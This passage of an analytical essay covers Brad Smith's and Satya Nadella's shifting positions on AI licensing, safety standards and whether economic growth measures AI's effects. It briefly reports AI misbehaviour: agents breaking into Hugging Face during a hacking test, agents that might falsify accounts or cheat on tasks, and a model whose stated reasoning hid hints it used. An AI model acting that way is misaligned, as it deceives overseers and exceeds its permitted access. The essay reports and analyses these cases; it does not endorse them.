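| Government as a customer | Have suppliers attest to managing risks | Adopt AI and so help it spread |
| Chip exports | Data centres help enforce the controls | Keep security standards, end numerical caps |
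| Universities | Computing power, partly to study AI safety | More money for basic research |

The January post is weaker evidence of a reversal than it first seems. Smith warned there against slowing companies with "heavy-handed regulations", but the phrase appears in the part about exports, and his next sentence asks for a pragmatic export control policy. Earlier in the same part, he praised democracies for cooperating on regulation. Judging by the post alone, he may simply have stopped mentioning licences to an incoming president who was unlikely to want them.

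Smith went further in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman, who had asked for licensing two years before, said it would be disastrous. Smith agreed, and added that the country, including the states, had to be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", of which a licence to deploy a model is one.

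Cruz had just given the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used an enormous amount of computing, so it was about as narrow as the blueprint, and it did not even require a licence. Smith might have meant only broad schemes that cover ordinary software, but Cruz's example gave him an opportunity to say that he still favoured a licence for a few models, if he did.

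Smith still wanted the government to play a role. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that the four executives at the hearing had urged a hands-off approach, but that describes Altman better than Smith. When asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, Altman said no and Smith said yes. Smith also told the U.S. Senate that America could not influence other countries' rules if it had none of its own: "You must do something." He was thinking of privacy, where Congress never passed a general law and most large American companies now follow Europe's. In written answers after the hearing, he supported a general privacy law, risk-based guardrails, voluntary security standards and the federal centre that tests AI models.

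Microsoft also kept much of the licensing scheme in its own internal rules. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), published three months before the hearing, the company screened any model that used more than 10^26 operations in its main phase of training, and any other model it expected to be at the frontier. Models that did well enough in the screening went on to deeper tests of whether they could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks, or could do expert work on their own. Microsoft promised to pause development if it found a risk it could not reduce enough.

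As in the blueprint, computing came before capabilities, and testing before release. But Microsoft's own executives made the final decision. Smith had written in 2023 that society should not leave such matters to "good judgment and self-restraint alone".

Smith reversed himself on licensing, and the new audience explains only part of the change. He still wanted companies to test dangerous models, but he no longer asked for an outside authority that could refuse permission. He told the senators this was because preapproval would slow innovation, an objection that also applied to the licences he had proposed in 2023. Events may also have changed his mind, since by 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model that no American licence could have prevented.

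Microsoft has been more willing to accept regulation in Europe. It spent part of 2024 preparing to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). In the summer of 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they follow the Act. It asks developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but does not require them to get a licence.

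The law then changed the company's internal rules. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) replaced the company's own computing threshold with a promise to screen any model covered by the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York. It also added loss of human control and harmful manipulation, which the EU code also names, to the company's list of dangers. The framework was less strict about repeating the deeper tests. Microsoft had promised to do so at least every six months, but now it would do so only after a material change in a model's risks.

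In 2023 Smith counted almost 150 reviews of sensitive uses of AI in 11 months. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) puts the number at more than 450 in the year to June 2026, nearly three times the earlier rate. We cannot tell from these totals how many products the reviewers changed or stopped.

### Adoption and opposition since 2025

Microsoft has started to measure diffusion. In a January 2026 report, it estimated that about one person in six worldwide had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 64% of its working-age population, and the United States ranked 24th, with 28%. If Smith is right about how countries gain from technology, that ranking should worry Americans even if their companies build the best models. But Microsoft derives these figures from its own usage data, and they count anyone who used an AI product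 at all, so they don't distinguish occasional personal use from use that changes how a firm works.

Microsoft's data centres have met local opposition that Smith did not expect. In May 2025 he told the senators that the biggest problem with permits was federal, not local. Later that year Microsoft dropped plans for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. In January 2026 Smith promised communities near Microsoft's data centres that the company would pay enough for electricity to keep its costs off other customers' bills, replenish more water than it used, seek no local property tax breaks, and train local people for jobs. Microsoft had already proposed paying a higher electricity rate elsewhere in Wisconsin to fund improvements to the grid.

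These promises addressed two of the main complaints, bills and water, but did not settle the argument. In November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. In Nadella's terms, these voters were refusing social permission. Many of them may well want economic growth but not want to live next to the data centres that Smith thinks it requires.

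Microsoft is also missing from the main voluntary safety agreement in the United States, which the White House signed with AI companies in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Microsoft may have declined, or the White House may not have asked it. OpenAI's promise should cover the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells, but not those Microsoft builds itself. In October, a few weeks after the signing, Smith again called for safety standards, this time global ones.

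## Does economic growth measure what matters about AI?

Both men now ask for safety standards as well as growth, so neither seems to think growth alone can show whether AI is going well. How much growth can show depends on what GDP counts, how quickly a powerful technology raises it, whether it reflects harm, and who receives the extra income.

### What GDP counts

GDP counts a service at its price, so a free service adds almost nothing to it, however useful people find it. If a tenant pays a lawyer $200 to write to her landlord, GDP includes the $200. If she gets an equally good letter from a free chatbot instead, she is $200 better off, but GDP is $200 lower until she spends the money on something else. GDP understates a service's benefits most where they are largest. Nadella told Patel that very cheap AI for healthcare in developing countries "would be the biggest change ever", but a diagnosis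 that saved a child's life would add only its price to that year's GDP, even if that were two cents.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure these unpriced gains by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. With about 82 million adult users, that came to $97 billion for 2024, many times what AI companies earned from those users but only about a third of one percent of American GDP. If a billion people around the world valued AI as highly, the total would be about $1.2 trillion a year, or little more than 1% of a $100 trillion economy, and it would add to growth only while it was rising. Meeting Nadella's benchmark would take about 7 points of extra growth every year. So GDP probably understates what AI is worth to people, but the gains it misses are too small to bring growth to 10%.

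Delay is a better explanation for slow growth. Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. Ten of them spend a year rebuilding its procedures around AI, and output falls from $10 million to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm now has procedures that may be worth more than the lost $1 million. When those procedures start to raise output, the statistics will overstate the improvement because they left out the investment. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. Electricity followed a similar course. According to the historian Paul David, many factories at first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and changed little else. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had put a motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor.

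Data-centre construction distorts GDP in the opposite direction. This is the supply-side growth that Nadella wanted to exclude, and economists disagree widely about how much of it there has been in the United States:

- Jason Furman, a former White House economist, calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. He took those categories out of GDP and found that the rest had hardly grown.
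- The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis added up the contributions of AI-related investment over the first nine months of 2025 and got 39% of growth.
- Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025.

Furman's share is so high partly because the economy grew slowly in those six months, which makes any contribution a larger share of the total. Most of the remaining difference comes from imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, but statisticians subtract the same amount for imports, so US GDP does not change. Of the three, only Hatzius subtracted imports.

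US GDP excludes the value of imported chips, but a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Texas counts fully towards world GDP. Nadella's global benchmark is therefore more exposed to the building boom than the American figures are. If companies spent $300 billion more on data centres this year than last, world growth could be 0.3 percentage points higher before anyone had used them. This boost to growth would disappear once spending levelled off, even at a record high.

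Estimates of how much AI helps its users are more modest. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers how much time generative AI saved them. In 2025 their answers amounted to 1.6% of all working hours. From this, using a standard model of production, the researchers estimated that AI had raised productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, or a little under half a point a year. The method relies on workers' own estimates and assumes that they put the saved time to good use. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries. In the results, published in February 2026, more than 80% reported that AI had had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a point a year, which is within the OECD's range of 0.2 to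 0.6.

Nadella could get closer to measuring what he wants by looking at productivity in industries that buy AI but don't sell it. A slowdown in data-centre construction would also help, because if growth held up while that spending fell, the demand he was asking for would be real.

### How far capability can run ahead of growth

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. Yet forecasts for American growth are still only a little above 2%. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

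AI capability can run far ahead of economic growth, and Nadella agrees. He said in September that what models can do had far outpaced their adoption, according to the transcript published by 林. He attributed the gap to the time it takes to reorganise a company and to a shortage of good products. Coding agents, for instance, became really useful only when developers gave them access to a file system.

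Mathematics is also an unusually easy field for a capable model to succeed in, because a computer can check the proof and nobody has to reorganise a department to use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They accept that AI is transformative, but they expect the pace at which it transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They contrast this with the belief, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will overcome these human and organisational obstacles.

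The idea comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. The essay distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argues that each has its own speed limit. A hospital, for example, has to find out how a system fails before it can safely rely on it, and a cleverer model would still need a trial. The main reply is that agents may need much less reorganisation than earlier technologies did, because they can use software made for people. New firms could also build themselves around AI and take business from slower ones. That has not shown up in world growth yet, but AI need not take as long as electricity did.

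Economists disagree about how large AI's economic effect will eventually be, as well as how quickly it will arrive. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast is the best known of the modest ones. He estimates that about 20% of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6% of all tasks. He estimates that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two percentages gives an efficiency gain of 0.66% over the decade.

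These inputs now look too low. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the savings came from experiments with 2023 chatbots. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with other studies and got about 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times as much. Even very generous inputs would not bring this method near 10%. If AI affected 30% of tasks and cut their cost by 30%, efficiency would rise by 9% in a decade, or about 0.9 points a year. The method treats AI as a way of doing existing work more cheaply, and there is a limit to how much that can save.

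People who model much faster growth treat AI as extra workers, as Patel did. An economy can then use this year's output to build more machines, which produce more output next year. If machines can do all the work, the growth rate is roughly the share of output invested times the yearly output per dollar of capital, minus depreciation. With 30% invested, 50 cents of output a year from each dollar and 5% depreciation, that gives 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.05, or 10%. Growth would be faster still if AI also did research that improved the machines. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and concluded that it is plausible for growth to be about ten times faster than today's if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted.

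That model's result depends on AI doing all the tasks. If some necessary tasks still need people, they limit total output. The economist Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. In a simple version of his model, tasks substitute poorly for one another, and AI supplies some of them for free in unlimited quantity. If those tasks made up a share s of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). For tasks that made up a third of costs, that is an increase of only 50%.

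By this reasoning, Nadella's benchmark is demanding. After ten years, an economy growing at 10% a year is about 1.93 times as large as one growing at 3%. To produce that difference, s has to be about 48%, which means that within a decade AI would have to do, almost for free, work that now accounts for nearly half of all costs. Office work alone might not be enough, so meeting the benchmark depends a good deal on robots.

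The industries that adopted AI first should provide early evidence. If productivity in computing and publishing does not speed up even though most firms there use AI, slow adoption cannot be the whole explanation, and weak links become a more likely one. If productivity jumps, the forecasts of fast growth will deserve more weight.

### Whether growth can warn of harm

Governments could learn something about AI's risks from fast growth, because AI that raised world growth to 10% would be running much of the economy, and its failures would matter a great deal. But the first official estimate of US GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends, and AI could do serious harm long before any acceleration in growth.

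Even large accidents barely show in GDP. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying surgeries. The insurer Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion, or about 0.02% of US GDP. A firm that buys new security software after such an event adds to GDP, because software counts as investment. Growth can also be high in a year when many people die. The world economy grew by more than 6% in 2021 as it recovered from the first year of the pandemic, but the World Health Organization estimates that excess deaths that year were more than twice those of 2020.

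The critics are right that slow growth is no evidence that AI is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were not working for customers, and the world economy was growing at an ordinary rate of about 3%.

Nadella does not rely on growth for that purpose. He had told Patel that a human must be liable for what an AI system does. In September 2026, he backed outside evaluators during a debate about slowing AI development, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026). In the interview that 林 transcribed, he welcomed the idea of independent testers working inside the laboratories, provided they did not collude with the developers. He warned that an agent told to improve a company's working capital might falsify the company's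 accounts. He also said a laboratory should pause a release to fix a serious enough defect, as a database company would if its product were losing customers' data.

The comparison with databases is only partly convincing. An engineer can usually reproduce a database fault and check that the repair worked, but a model that behaves well during a test may still behave badly later. Nadella conceded in that interview that nobody fully understands why agents cheat on their tasks.

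By October Nadella sounded less confident. He said on the podcast 20VC that he had expected alignment, the problem of making AI act on human values and goals, to resolve itself as models improved. The models had improved as he expected, but the problem remained, and he now thought it might be harder and of a different kind, according to a Chinese report of the episode, IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉：以前我认为AI越强大也会越安全，现在不信了* (2026). Earlier that month he advised companies to treat AI models as an insider threat and design their defences as if an attacker had already compromised the model.

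At the DealBook Summit in November, Nadella said of alignment that "if it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt" (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella says AI-found bugs will make outages more likely*). He wanted to ban models whose reasoning people cannot read. Such a ban would need a way to check that the readable text matches what the model did. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one.

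He also described a harm that AI is already causing. Banks used to test a critical software fix for a week, but AI now helps attackers exploit flaws so quickly that banks install fixes immediately, and some will cause outages. Microsoft's Outlook service had failed the week before, but Nadella blamed an old bug, not a rushed fix, and told CNBC that the company should have tested for it.

In his December essay, he called the pacing of AI development "the right debate to have" (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella says AI is already capable enough for much office work*). He explained that developers do not yet know how to keep models aligned and safe as they scale them. He also welcomed the White House's September agreement with other AI companies.

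With these remarks, Nadella answers the charge that he ignores safety, but his aims still conflict. He wants AI in wide use quickly, yet he thinks each agent inside a company is a possible insider threat, and wider use means more agents. If alignment is as hard as he now believes, a government may have to choose between faster growth and more time for testing, and it cannot make that choice from a growth figure.

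### Who gains

Total output can rise while workers as a group earn less. When a machine takes over a task, the income from that task goes to the machine's owner. Workers can still come out ahead if the economy grows enough to raise demand for the work they continue to do, or if new kinds of work appear. In this example, wages start at 60% of output and AI cuts that share to 45%:

| | Before AI | After modest growth | After ten years at 10% |
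|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 130 | 259 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Wages | 60 | 58.5 | 117 |
| Income of owners | 40 | 71.5 | 142 |

If labour's share of income falls to 45% while output rises by a modest 30%, total wages fall slightly. At Nadella's 10% growth rate, the same fall in share leaves total wages almost twice as high as before, and workers as a group would be worse off only if their share fell below about 23%. Fast growth therefore makes it easier to compensate people who lose their jobs. But AI that could produce such growth might push labour's share far below 45%, and total wages don't show which workers receive them.

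Nadella has increasingly judged AI partly by whether its gains are spread widely. In June 2026 he told the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork that the whole economy has to be at the frontier, not just one model or three firms. He wanted every company to own AI as well as employ people (*Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy*, 2026).

If AI is hurting workers, it may be hurting the young first, because employers often give beginners the routine tasks that AI does well. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount had not noticeably fallen.

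In November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as higher interest rates or a generally weak market for beginners. American layoff figures are also inconclusive. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million total layoffs in a typical month. But that count doesn't include companies that stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off.

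Together, the studies make it likely that AI has affected young workers in the United States and France, but they don't show by how much. Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several years to see whether those who can't get jobs exposed to AI find equally good work elsewhere. GDP and the overall unemployment rate, which was 4.0% in the United States in November, don't measure this.

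### Microsoft's interest in the test

A company that sells AI to other businesses has an obvious reason to say that business use is what counts. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, found Nadella's December essay persuasive but also "convenient" for the company that offers Copilot. The same suspicion applies to judging AI by economic growth. According to Constantin, Nadella said at DealBook that Microsoft could trail the frontier while using far less computing power. Such a company does better if customers judge AI by business results than by who has the most capable model.

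The test is not easy for Microsoft to pass, even if the company's interest explains why Nadella might like it. Selling more Copilot seats is not enough, because customers can pay for software that barely changes what they produce. Nor is building more data centres, if the growth has to come from demand. Statistical agencies calculate GDP, so Microsoft cannot improve its score by choosing a more flattering benchmark. A year of record AI revenue and 3% world growth would be a disappointment by Nadella's own standard. The only date he has given for faster growth is about 20 years away, with luck, and he is likely to have left the job well before then.
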